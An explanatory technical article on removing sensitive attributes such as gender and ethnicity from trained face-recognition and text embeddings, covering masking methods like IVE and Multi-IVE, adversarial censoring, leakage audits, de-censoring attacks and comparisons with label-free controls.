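# Removing sensitive information from trained representations by masking, and the leakage that remains through proxies

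## What trained representations reveal, and what removal after training sets out to do

A representation, also called an embedding, is the vector of numbers that a trained machine-learning model computes from an input for use in later steps. These vectors often contain information about the people behind the inputs, such as their gender, race or medical history, though nobody trained the model to learn it. Researchers have developed many methods for removing such a trait after training. Some switch off part of the vector, while others transform all of it. But a trait that seems to have gone can often still be inferred from what remains.

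A face recognition network, for example, turns a photograph into a vector. It is trained to give similar vectors to photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors to photographs of different people. When somebody enrols, the system stores one vector for that person, called a template. At the next visit, it computes a new vector from the camera image and accepts the visitor if that vector points in nearly the same direction as the template. The network never receives labels for gender or ethnicity.

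The vectors still reveal both gender and ethnicity. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran about 3.1 million labelled photographs through an already trained recognition network whose vectors have 512 entries. They then trained several kinds of classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector alone, and tested them on people who were not in the training photographs. The best classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each group) of 96.0%, where guessing gives 50%. For ethnicity, sorted into four groups, the figure was 90.0%, where guessing gives 25%.

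The *sensitive attribute*, written Z, is the trait that somebody wants to hide or neutralise, here gender or ethnicity. The *task label*, written W, is what the representation is meant to predict, here the person's identity. An *attacker* or *probe* is a classifier trained on the vectors to predict Z, and *leakage* is how far it beats chance. *Utility* is how well the vectors still do their intended job. Öztürk and colleagues measure utility as the share of genuine pairs (two images of one person) that the system accepts when its threshold lets through one in a thousand pairs of different people. With nothing removed, that share is 97.6%.

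A *mask* is a vector of zeros and ones, or of values in between, that multiplies the representation entry by entry. The mask (1, 0, 1) turns (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) into (0.8, 0, 0.5). Masks can also act inside the network, on its units or weights. *Eraser* is the wider term for any transformation fitted to data to remove an attribute. Erasers include masks as well as projections, which remove a vector's components along chosen directions. The hard part is reducing leakage while keeping utility high. An eraser that sends every face to the same vector leaks nothing, but its output can't be used to recognise anyone.

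### Why models learn traits outside their task

The face recognition result may arise because gender is a fixed property of a person, so a vector good enough to single out the person is bound to carry it. That explanation does not cover the experiments in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019), where the task and the trait were almost unrelated.

Researchers trained a small image network on about 23,000 face photographs only to tell men from women, then trained an attacker model to predict race from the network's last internal layer. The attacker was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Race was of little use for predicting gender, because the two were nearly uncorrelated in the photographs (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association, was 0.035).

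Song and Shmatikov also retrained the gender classifier four times, each time on faces of a single race, and applied each version to faces of all four races. The attacker still scored between 60.8% and 62.0% at identifying race from the vectors, about as well as before. Since each network had been trained on only one race, it cannot have learned the distinction from contrasts between races in its training data.

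On their account, the network had learned general features for describing faces, which serve many purposes. They trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive attribute, compared the two layer by layer, and found that the early layers were very similar and became so early in training. They also conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards such general features, and show in support that a gender classifier trained on 500 people moves further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of images of 50 people. That comparison measures how far the layers moved, not how much more they would reveal, so this part of the explanation is still a guess. The networks were also tiny by current standards, but the 2026 figures for a full-scale recognition network give no reason to think that the problem went away as models grew.

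### Why deleting the attribute from the inputs fails

Removing a sensitive attribute from the data before training, for example by dropping the gender column from a table of applicants, is called *fairness through unawareness*. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that this approach is ineffective because other features redundantly encode the missing column. A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute but is not the attribute itself. A single feature, such as the first name on a CV, can be enough to reveal the attribute, but so can a combination of features that each reveal little, such as a person's browsing history.

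Weak proxies are more troublesome in combination, because together they can predict an attribute accurately. Suppose that a data set has 101 yes-or-no features, each of which matches a person's gender 60% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another. Someone screening the features one by one would worry little about a 60% match, but a majority vote over all 101 gets the gender right about 98% of the time. If fifty of them are deleted, a vote over the remaining 51 is still right about 93% of the time. Real features overlap, so combining them helps less than this, but it still helps. For that reason, Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the other features together, and measure the strength of the data set's proxies by how well the classifier does.

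One of the data sets that Song and Shmatikov used contains the medical records of more than 55,000 patients, reduced to 112 binary features, with the information on age removed. They trained a network on these features to predict whether a standard index of mortality risk was above zero. An attacker then used the network's internal vectors to place patients in one of nine age bands with 32.5% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common band. The network's only input was the 112 features, so whatever the vectors revealed about age must have remained in those features after the deletion.

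For photographs, speech and free text the remedy is not even well defined. A picture of a face has no gender column to drop.

### Why people intervene after training

*Post-hoc removal* means changing the representation after training, while leaving the original model's weights as they are or, at most, switching some of them off. The reasons for waiting until then are mostly practical. Retraining a large model is expensive. In face recognition, it also changes every vector the model produces, so old templates no longer match new ones, and Öztürk and colleagues point out that the operator would have to enrol every person again. An eraser avoids this because the operator can apply it to both stored templates and new vectors. Many organisations also use someone else's model. They receive its vectors, or a copy of the model that they lack the data to retrain, so they can only change its output.

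Unlike removal after training, redaction changes the input before the model sees it, for instance by striking names from a document or altering a photograph slightly so that gender classifiers fail on it. It needs the original inputs, which a system that has kept only vectors no longer has.

The other approach trains the model from the start to hide the attribute. In its most common form, which Song and Shmatikov call censoring by adversarial training, two parties play against each other during training. A second network, the discriminator D, tries to predict Z from the representation. The encoder E, which computes the representation, and the classifier C, which predicts W from it, are trained together to get W right and to make the discriminator fail:

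min over E, C · max over D · of the average of [ γ log p(Z | E(x)) − log p(W | E(x)) ]

The first term grows when the discriminator does well at Z, and the second shrinks when the classifier does well at W. γ sets the weight given to hiding Z relative to predicting W. In the face experiment, this lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 62.2% to 53.3%, with almost no loss of gender accuracy. The attacker's accuracy was still well above the 42.5% achieved by guessing, and attackers can regain part of what they lost.

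Some post-hoc methods use the same game but freeze the encoder and train only the eraser. This is a disadvantage because an encoder in training can, in principle, learn another way to do its task, whereas an eraser can work only with the features that the finished encoder computes.

### Two aims: privacy and fairness

People remove sensitive attributes from representations for two reasons, and a method can succeed at one while failing at the other. The *privacy aim* is that nobody who obtains the treated vectors can infer the attribute, whatever classifier they train. The *fairness aim* is that the decisions a system makes from the vectors do not depend on the attribute.

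Suppose an employer scores job applications by applying a formula to a language model's vectors. If the formula puts no weight on anything in the vectors that is associated with gender, the scores do not depend on gender, and the fairness aim is met. But someone who stole the vectors could still train a probe to predict the gender of nearly every applicant, so the privacy aim fails, and inspecting the scores would not reveal this.

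If the treated vector is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute Z, then so is any decision based on the vector alone. Real erasers rarely achieve independence, however, and this guarantee does not hold if even a small leak remains. Independence also does not ensure that the system makes mistakes equally often for each group. In the tests by Öztürk and colleagues, attribute removal brought the groups' false acceptance rates closer together, but the system also rejected more of the people it should have recognised.

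The choice between the aims also matters for policy. Song and Shmatikov concluded that it may be impossible to list, let alone control, what a model learns, and that regulators should focus on how organisations apply models and accept that the models may continue to recognise sensitive traits. Ceccon and colleagues expect some policymakers to go further and ask practitioners to find and remove the strong proxies in their systems. Vectors that reveal race are acceptable under the first position if nobody misuses them, but under the second the presence of the information is itself a fault, even when the worry is discrimination rather than theft.

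### Who holds the vectors, and who holds the labels

A claim that an eraser protects privacy means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker has and can do. The attacker first needs the vectors. In face recognition, they may come from a stolen database or from one that its owner shared. They may also come from a service that splits a model between a phone and a server. The phone computes the first layers and sends the resulting vector to the server, which computes the rest. The server's operator can then see the vector, even though the photograph stays on the phone.

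Next, the attacker needs labelled examples. Song and Shmatikov assume that the attacker has a separate collection of inputs with known values of Z, and can run inputs through the encoder and collect the vectors. The collection need not come from the same source as the victims' data. This requirement is modest, since many labelled face data sets are public. To attack a treated system, the attacker also needs examples that have gone through the eraser. Öztürk and colleagues assume an attacker who holds labelled, treated templates of some people and can train any classifier on them to predict the attribute of other people.

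The restriction to *other* people matters because someone who already holds a labelled template of the victim can match it to another template of the victim, as the system is designed to allow, and copy the label across. No eraser that preserves recognition can prevent this. A milder form of this problem arises wherever the task label is correlated with the sensitive attribute.

The defender also needs labels, because most erasers are fitted to vectors with known values of Z, and some need the task label as well. A defender can therefore target only traits that someone thought to list and has data on, while an attacker can choose any trait. When the aim is fairness, there may be no attacker. The risk is then that the organisation's own classifier uses a proxy without anyone intending it.

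Data protection law can restrict the collection of labels for Z. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the restriction also covers data from which such a trait can be inferred (Baker McKenzie, *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU AI Act, which lets providers and deployers process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. A defender whose only aim is privacy has to find another legal ground. A proposed change to the GDPR, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, would require companies to remove special-category data that they find in a model, or to shield it where removal would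 mean re-engineering the model. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported in October that the European Parliament would not settle its position on the package before February.

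## How leakage is measured

To measure how much sensitive information an eraser leaves behind, an auditor trains classifiers to predict that information from the treated vectors, as an attacker would, and tests their accuracy on people excluded from the training data. A score clearly above chance shows that some of the information remains. A low score is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have chosen or trained the classifiers poorly.

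### The steps of an audit

The auditor first freezes the eraser, because developers who keep adjusting it against the auditor's classifiers may end up with one that defeats only those classifiers.

Next, the auditor splits the data by person, not by photograph. Otherwise, a classifier could match a new photograph to a known person and copy the label, without learning anything about gender in general. In one test by Öztürk and colleagues, a neural network got the gender right for 88.7% of the photographs it had trained on, but its balanced accuracy on new people was 51.7%. They also removed from the test sets anyone who shared a name with a person in the training data.

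The eraser and the attacker also need to be fitted and trained on different people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides its face photographs into five parts by identity and its chest X-rays into five parts by patient. It holds out each part in turn for testing, then uses 80% of the remaining people to fit the eraser and 20% to train the attackers.

The auditor then runs the attackers' training data through the finished eraser and trains new attackers from scratch on the result. Öztürk and colleagues use four kinds, because each is good at finding a different sort of pattern:

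- logistic regression, which separates the groups with a flat boundary
- a neural network with four hidden layers
- a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training vectors

Finally, the auditor tests every attacker on the unseen people and reports the highest score, because no single attacker is always the strongest. Across 196 trained versions of earlier erasers, the neural network was the strongest on 127 and the support vector classifier on 46.

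Taking the highest of several scores biases the result slightly upwards, since each score is partly due to luck. To measure the bias, Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the gender labels among people 1,000 times, so that any success would be luck, and recomputed the highest score each time. The 97.5th percentile of these scores was between 50.0% and 51.4%, depending on the setting. Öztürk and colleagues call leakage of up to 52.5% "near chance", which is a looser standard than no detectable leakage. Only four settings of their own eraser, counting both gender and ethnicity, scored no better than luck would explain.

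### What counts as chance

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of people the attacker gets right. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, an attacker named the person in a photograph with 33.7% accuracy. This is a severe leak, because there were 500 people to choose from and always naming the most common one gives 1.4%. In another of their tasks, the attacker had to say whether two heads came from the same photograph. Always giving the more common answer to that question scores 68.5%, so an attacker with that accuracy would have shown no leak.

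Even with two classes, the accuracy of guessing depends on how balanced they are. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports the best result from three additional attackers on each of two sets of tweets. On the first set it was 64.1%, compared with 63.1% for guessing, and on the second it was 57.3%, compared with 50.1%. The leak is therefore worse on the second set, although the attacker's accuracy is lower.

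Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the attacker's success rates on each group. An attacker that always gives the same answer is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone else, so with K groups it scores 1/K whatever their sizes. About 77% of the training photographs that Öztürk and colleagues labelled for ethnicity show white people, so always guessing "white" on them would give about 77% accuracy but, with four groups, only 25% balanced accuracy.

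Many attackers output a score rather than a yes or no, and for these He and colleagues use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the attacker gives a randomly chosen person with the trait a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Scores unrelated to the trait give 0.5 on average, however rare the trait is. Measuring leakage among people who share a task label requires a separate, conditional audit, because balanced accuracy and AUROC don't isolate it when computed over everybody at once.

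For a binary trait, an attacker's score reliably below chance also indicates leakage, because the attacker can reverse its answers. *MANCE* (2026) therefore ranks erasers by how far the attacker's score is from chance in either direction.

### What a score can prove

Information theory makes precise why high and low scores carry such different weight. Write R for the treated representation. The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain the sensitive attribute is before anyone looks at R. If half the population is female, the entropy of gender is 1 bit. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing R. The difference is the mutual information:

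I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

It is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. Nobody can compute it directly, because that requires the true probability p(z | r) of each value of the trait for each possible vector. But an attacker supplies an estimate of that probability, q(z | r), which the auditor can score by its *log loss*, −log q(z | r), where z is the person's true value. The loss is small when the attacker gave the true value a high probability.

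For one fixed vector r, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(z | r) log q(z | r) = −Σ p(z | r) log p(z | r) + Σ p(z | r) log [ p(z | r) / q(z | r) ]

The first part on the right is the uncertainty that r leaves about Z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they agree. Averaging over all vectors shows that the attacker's expected log loss is at least H(Z | R). Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives the bound:

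I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − (attacker's expected log loss)

Suppose an attacker always gives the correct gender a probability of 80%. Its log loss is 0.32 bits, so the vectors must contain at least 0.68 bits of information about gender. This lower bound holds even if the attacker is flawed, because a better attacker would only raise it.

An attacker that ignores the vector and always answers "50% female" has a log loss of exactly 1 bit, so the bound is zero. It would get the same result on the untreated face vectors, even though a competent classifier predicts gender from them with 96.0% balanced accuracy. An attacker's chance-level performance therefore proves nothing about the vectors. The bound falls short of the true leakage by the attacker's own error, and the auditor doesn't know how large that error is.

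Balanced accuracy gives a similar bound, which Öztürk and colleagues derive from a standard result called Fano's inequality. For two groups of equal size and a balanced accuracy b of at least one half, it reads:

I(Z; R) ≥ 1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

A classifier accuracy of 96.0% implies that the vectors contain at least 0.76 bits of information about gender. An accuracy of 62.2% implies a minimum of only 0.04 bits, though the true amount may be far higher.

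Both bounds concern the attacker's expected performance in the population. An audit estimates this performance from a sample, so the attacker must be tested on people it was not trained on. An attacker that had memorised the test people's labels would have a tiny log loss even if the vectors of new people revealed nothing. No classifier gives an upper bound on leakage, so chance performance by the attackers tried does not establish that an eraser "fully removes" a trait.

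### When the classifier used in training is at chance

Many methods train against a classifier that tries to predict the trait. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed why that classifier's failure should not be used as the measure of success.

One experiment trained a small recurrent network to classify tweets as positive or negative, and a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the first network's vectors. The race labels came from an automatic method that used the author's location and choice of words, so race was unusually visible in the language. There were 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. When the first network was trained without the adversary, a classifier could predict race from its vectors with 64.5% accuracy.

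After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0% and the removal looked complete. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets for training and evaluation, but it reached 56.0%. On a fresh set of 166,000 tweets, it reached 59.7%. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. In three other combinations of task and trait, the adversary finished within four points of chance, while the later attacker reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

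One possible explanation was that the network had removed the sensitive information from the vectors of its training tweets but not from those of new tweets. This was tested by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and evaluating them on the other 10%. If the explanation were right, these attackers should have scored about 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce leakage by strengthening the adversary. They used hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, gave the adversary's objective more weight, and trained against several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, a later attacker's accuracy at predicting race fell to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. No configuration was best in every case, and none stopped the leakage completely.

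The gap probably arises because the two networks change together during training. The adversary is always being fitted to a recent version of the vectors, and the other network can defeat it by moving the trait to directions that the adversary has stopped using. A new attacker can train on fixed vectors for as long as necessary.

Networks developed since 2018 can still leak information that the classifier used during training misses. Öztürk and colleagues trained a variant of their eraser for face vectors at four strengths of the privacy objective. The classifier used during training predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, but a neural network trained afterwards on the same models' vectors reached at least 62.2%.

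They could also point to a specific mechanism in this variant. The privacy objective acted on a copy of each vector with random noise added, while the system would store the noise-free vector, rescaled to length one. If training shrinks the vector, the noise hides gender in the noisy copy. But the rescaling undoes the shrinking, so the stored vector is unchanged and reveals as much as before. The variant was not their final method, and the size of its gap is weak evidence about other erasers. Still, it shows that a classifier used in training can stay at chance accuracy across a wide range of privacy settings while the trait remains readable.

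### De-censoring and other tailored attacks

An attacker who knows that somebody has treated the vectors can do more than train an ordinary classifier. Song and Shmatikov designed an attack called *de-censoring*, which tries to turn treated vectors back into a form from which the trait is easy to read. It needs only the labelled inputs and the access to the encoder that their ordinary attacker already has, and it works in three parts:

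1. The attacker trains a separate model of their own to predict the trait from the inputs. This model's internal vectors are a convenient description of the trait, since nobody has censored them.
2. The attacker runs each input through both models and trains a small network T to convert the protected vector into the uncensored one, by minimising the squared distance between them.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the trait from the converted vectors, then applies T and the classifier to the victim's vector.

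In the face experiment, de-censoring raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. In a scene-recognition task, censoring had reduced the attacker's accuracy from 31.0% to 12.6%, and de-censoring raised it to 19.7%. The gains were mostly smaller against a second kind of censoring, which removes details of the input in general as well as the sensitive trait.

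T takes only the protected vector as input, so it cannot add information about the victim. Everything the attack recovers was already in that vector, but the ordinary attacker had not learned to use it. In terms of the bound, de-censoring reduces the attacker's own error.

Measuring the leakage from some defences requires an attack designed for them. PE-MIU, one of the methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested, cuts each face vector into blocks and stores the blocks in random order. A standard classifier does badly on these vectors because it relies on each entry keeping its position. But the vectors still contain the information. With blocks of 32 or more entries, an attacker who first works out the original order can bring leakage within 11 percentage points of its level without protection.

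### How audits go wrong

The most basic error is to test on the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. demonstrate it with LEACE, an eraser that makes the average vector the same for every group in its fitting data. Once the averages are equal, the best linear classifier on that data gives everybody the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This result is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the eraser works. In tests on new people, with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models, a linear attacker's average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and a neural network's was between 0.863 and 0.903.

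Relying on one weak attacker can be worse than testing on the wrong data, as the last two figures suggest. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage after adversarial training than an earlier paper had, and they point out that the earlier paper used logistic regression, which is weaker than the network it had trained against. A neural network can also miss leakage. On one of the tweet sets in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, where guessing gives 50.1%, a four-layer network scored 52.9% but a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 57.3%.

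Measured leakage also depends on the attacker's training data. Öztürk and colleagues normally train their attackers on one collection of photographs and test them on another. When they instead trained attackers on half of the people in the test collection and tested them on the other half, the ethnicity leakage for one setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, where chance is 25%. How realistic this attack is depends on what labelled examples an attacker can get, but an audit that omits it may greatly underestimate leakage.

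Another error is to skip standardisation (subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation). Some erasers push all vectors towards one direction, so that different people's vectors differ only slightly. In the strongest case that Öztürk and colleagues describe, a deep network trained on such raw vectors labelled every test photograph as male, for a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. A network trained on standardised versions of the same vectors, with the two groups weighted equally, scored 70.4%. Standardising is reversible, so it adds no information, but it rescales the differences so that the network can learn from them.

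*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) proposes checking whether a very flexible classifier can memorise its training data. If it can't fit even those labels, the groups probably overlap in the vectors, which is stronger evidence than a low score on new data. But the network that labelled everyone male also failed to fit its training data, for purely technical reasons. The check is also too strict for face recognition, where vectors must distinguish individuals and an attacker can therefore memorise their labels. The paper warns that the classifier's flexibility must be chosen sensibly.

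The last error is to mistake a collapsed representation for a private one. *Representation collapse* happens when an eraser makes everyone's vectors nearly identical. Öztürk and colleagues detect it by comparing the average cosine similarity of pairs of vectors from the same person with that of pairs from different people. With no removal, the two averages differ by 0.741. For DVPF, a method that passes each vector through a noisy encoder and decoder, both averages were 0.995 at the strongest setting. Gender leakage was near chance, but the vectors were useless for recognition because the system accepted fewer than 0.1% of pairs from the same person.

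### Reporting leakage together with utility

A leakage figure alone can't show that an eraser works well. Most methods have a setting that trades privacy against utility, so a fair evaluation includes results across the full range of that setting, or compares methods at the same level of privacy or utility.

Öztürk and colleagues set a ceiling on leakage and report the best utility that each method achieves below it. The choice of ceiling can change the ranking, as it does for two earlier methods: IVE, which deletes the entries that best predict the trait, and FaRM, a small network that spreads out the vectors within each group. With gender leakage of at most 55%, the system accepts 80.0% of genuine pairs with FaRM and 54.8% with IVE. With a ceiling of 70%, IVE is ahead, at 87.2% against 84.6%, so a paper that reported only one setting of each method could have ranked either one first.

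*MANCE* sets a limit on how much an eraser may reduce accuracy on some other concept, and reports the lowest leakage within that limit. Some methods never meet the limit on some tasks, so the paper also counts the tasks on which each method has a result. A low average over a few easy tasks is weaker evidence than the same average over all tasks.

Curves from different papers are comparable only if the attackers are equally strong, since a weaker attacker makes every point look more private. The comparison also depends on how settings are chosen. Öztürk and colleagues pick each method's best settings using the test data, which they note favours methods with many settings, and their own has the most. They therefore also compare it with controls that shorten the vectors to the same length without using gender or ethnicity labels.

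Measuring utility takes as much care as measuring leakage. When Öztürk and colleagues cut each face vector down to four numbers, the system still accepted 72.6% of same-person pairs at a threshold that also accepted one in ten different-person pairs. At a threshold that accepted one in a thousand different-person pairs, which is closer to how such systems operate, it accepted 5.2% of same-person pairs.

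## Masking the coordinates that predict the attribute

The most direct way to remove an attribute from a trained representation is to find the coordinates (entries of the vector) that predict it and delete them, using the same mask for everybody. This works well if a few coordinates hold most of the information about the attribute, but that isn't the case in the face vectors researchers have tested.

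### Choosing what to delete

Terhörst and colleagues introduced Incremental Variable Elimination (IVE) for face templates in 2019. It chooses coordinates with an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts vectors through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one coordinate, such as whether coordinate 37 is above 0.2. A coordinate counts as important if the tests on it do much to separate the groups. The procedure has four steps:

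1. Standardise every coordinate, using the training data.
2. Train the ensemble to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining coordinates.
3. Rank those coordinates by their importance across the trees, and delete the top few.
4. Go back to step 2, until the chosen number of coordinates has gone.

Retraining is necessary because a coordinate's importance depends on which others are available. If two coordinates carry the same information, the trees may use one and nearly ignore the other, so the second looks unimportant until the first is deleted. Öztürk and colleagues used 30 trees in each ensemble and deleted ten coordinates per round. Unlike the original method, they fitted the trees to one average vector per person, which made training on 3.1 million photographs feasible.

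Multi-IVE, which Melzi and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same idea to principal components. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes of the space so that the first points in the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later axis points in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Multi-IVE trains the trees on the vectors' positions along these new axes, deletes the most important component and repeats. It then sets the deleted components to zero and rotates the vectors back. This masks coordinates on the rotated axes, but it is a projection on the original axes because each component mixes many of the original coordinates. The user can also protect the five leading components from deletion, which reduced recognition errors in the original study.

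### A signal spread thinly

A simple example shows why deleting coordinates can achieve so little. Suppose vectors have 512 independent coordinates and come from two equally large groups. Within each group, every coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1, and the group means differ by 0.1 on every coordinate. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is right only 52% of the time, so no coordinate looks worth deleting.

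The best classifier adds up all the coordinates it can see. With m coordinates, the average totals of the two groups are 0.1m apart. The variance of the total within a group is m, because the variances of independent quantities add up, so its standard deviation is √m. Dividing one by the other, the groups are 0.1√m standard deviations apart. The classifier puts its threshold halfway between them, and a person falls on the correct side with probability

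accuracy = Φ(0.1√m / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With all 512 coordinates, the accuracy is about 87%. Deleting half of them lowers it to 79%, and deleting 90%, which leaves 51, lowers it to 64%. To get below 55%, one would have to delete all but six. The decline is slow because of the square root: removing three quarters of the coordinates only halves the distance between the groups. Nor does it help to choose carefully, since every coordinate is equally informative and any ranking of them reflects chance.

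The same problem is easy on a different set of axes. Along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which gives every coordinate equal weight, the groups are 2.3 standard deviations apart, and along every axis at right angles to it they coincide. Deleting this one axis removes the whole signal and leaves the other 511 dimensions unchanged. Multi-IVE would find it here, provided that nobody had locked it, because the gap between the groups makes it the direction of greatest variance and therefore the first principal component. But PCA chooses directions by variance alone, so a principal component of real face vectors need not line up with an axis that separates the genders.

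The attribute also remains predictable after coordinates are deleted from real vectors. In *PASS*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) applied IVE to 512-entry vectors from two face recognition networks, deleting five coordinates in each of 20 rounds and leaving 412. A neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from the vectors fell from 82.1% to 80.2% for one recognition network and from 86.7% to 86.1% for the other. In the example above, deleting 100 coordinates lowers the accuracy from 87.1% to 84.5%.

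Öztürk and colleagues deleted far more coordinates. Removing 250 of the 512 reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 95.6%, and removing 400 reduced it to 92.7%. Leakage fell steeply only after that, to 82.4% with 450 removed and 59.2% with 490 removed.

Gender therefore remained predictable from the real vectors through even more deletions than the example suggests. If the gap between the groups is widened until 512 coordinates give 96.0%, the formula predicts 89% after 250 deletions and 79% after 400. The difference is probably because real coordinates carry overlapping information, so the remaining ones can make up for those deleted. The example also assumes that gender only shifts the averages. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, predicts gender from the untreated face vectors with only 65.1% balanced accuracy, so much of the signal must take a more complicated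 form.

### What deletion achieves without labels

IVE reduced gender leakage to 59.2% after deleting 490 coordinates. But only 22 coordinates remained, and leakage would also have fallen if those 22 had been chosen at random. A *label-free control* measures this effect by removing the same number of dimensions without using labels of the sensitive attribute.

Öztürk and colleagues used two controls that ignore the attribute labels. One keeps a random selection of coordinates and is the counterpart of IVE. The other, PCA truncation, keeps the leading principal components and is the counterpart of Multi-IVE. Using the labels helps a removal method only if it preserves more utility than these controls at the same leakage. Of the ten earlier methods they tested, only Multi-IVE had been published with a control of this kind, which eliminated coordinates in random order. In that comparison, random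 elimination of the original coordinates removed as much information about the attribute as Multi-IVE's selection did.

Their comparison applies every method to the vectors of one frozen face recognition network, trained with ArcFace, a standard method for that task. They fitted the methods and the attackers on VGGFace2, a collection of photographs, and tested them on two others, IJB-C for gender and recognition and RFW for ethnicity. They ran most methods at several settings and measured the leakage at each setting as the score of the strongest attacker from the four families described earlier.

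They measured recognition at thresholds that wrongly accept as few as one in ten thousand pairs of different people. Many of the earlier studies had instead reported the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal. Losses can be much larger at the stricter thresholds that real systems use than the equal error rate suggests.

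The table gives gender leakage for vectors cut to the same number of dimensions, with the equal error rate in brackets. Both are percentages, and lower is better. Untreated vectors have a leakage of 96.0% and an equal error rate of 1.4%. The table shows Multi-IVE without locked components.

| Dimensions kept | IVE | Random coordinates | Multi-IVE | PCA truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54.2 (8.9) | 55.9 (8.6) | 52.1 (19.8) | 54.6 (7.7) |
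| 22 | 59.2 (5.7) | 60.6 (5.3) | 52.4 (22.7) | 58.4 (5.0) |
| 42 | 70.6 (3.5) | 73.3 (3.6) | 55.6 (19.2) | 70.7 (3.2) |
| 62 | 82.4 (2.7) | 83.2 (2.9) | 60.2 (11.4) | 80.5 (2.6) |

IVE leaks 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points less than masking random coordinates. The random control was a single draw, so differences this small are weak evidence that the ranking helped at all. Nearly all of IVE's effect comes from having fewer coordinates, which is expected if the signal is spread across them.

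Using the labels reduces leakage when the number of components is fixed: with 128 kept, leakage is 75.2% for Multi-IVE and 93.4% for PCA truncation. But the components that reveal gender also help to tell people apart. At a threshold that accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people, the system accepts 90.2% of genuine pairs after Multi-IVE. After PCA truncation to 42 components, it accepts 92.0% and leakage is only 70.7%, so ignoring the labels and discarding more components would have worked better.

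With 42 components kept, locking the five leading components lowers Multi-IVE's equal error rate from 19.2% to 9.1% and slightly reduces leakage, to 54.4%. PCA truncation to 12 components gives an even lower error rate, 7.7%, at almost the same leakage.

For every setting of Multi-IVE with gender leakage between 54.6% and 91.0%, some control leaked no more and accepted at least as many genuine pairs at all four thresholds tested. The same was true of DVPF (the noisy encoder and decoder) and of PASS, a small network that Dhar and colleagues trained against several gender classifiers.

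IVE did somewhat better. Five of its settings fall in this range, and the controls beat only two of them. This seems to be more because the controls ran at only a few sizes than because IVE has any real advantage. One of the three unbeaten settings, IVE with 42 coordinates, leaks 70.6%. PCA truncation to 42 components has a lower equal error rate but leaks 70.7%, so it does not count as better. Another unbeaten IVE setting leaks 64.3% and lies between the controls with 22 and 42 components, the two closest sizes tested.

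### Ten earlier methods at equal leakage

The next table compares the methods at three ceilings on gender leakage. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs that the system accepts when it also accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. A dash means that no setting of the method brought leakage below the ceiling. Without removal, the figure is 97.6%.

| Method | Leakage up to 52.5% | Up to 60% | Up to 70% |
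|---|---|---|---|
| PCA truncation (control) | 5 | 82 | 82 |
| Random coordinates (control) | 4 | 69 | 79 |
| IVE | – | 79 | 87 |
| Multi-IVE | 16 | 69 | 69 |
| FaRM | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| PE-MIU | 65 | 88 | 95 |
| DVPF | 8 | 33 | 66 |
| PFRNet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE, INLP, SensitiveNets, PASS | – | – | – |
| TEMPER | 82 | 94 | 95 |

With a ceiling of 60%, PCA truncation beats nine of the ten earlier methods, and at 70% it beats seven. Some of the earlier methods fail because they target only simple patterns. LEACE and INLP remove what linear classifiers use, and PFRNet trains an autoencoder to give the groups the same averages and spreads. PE-MIU does well because of shuffling, which hides information without removing it.

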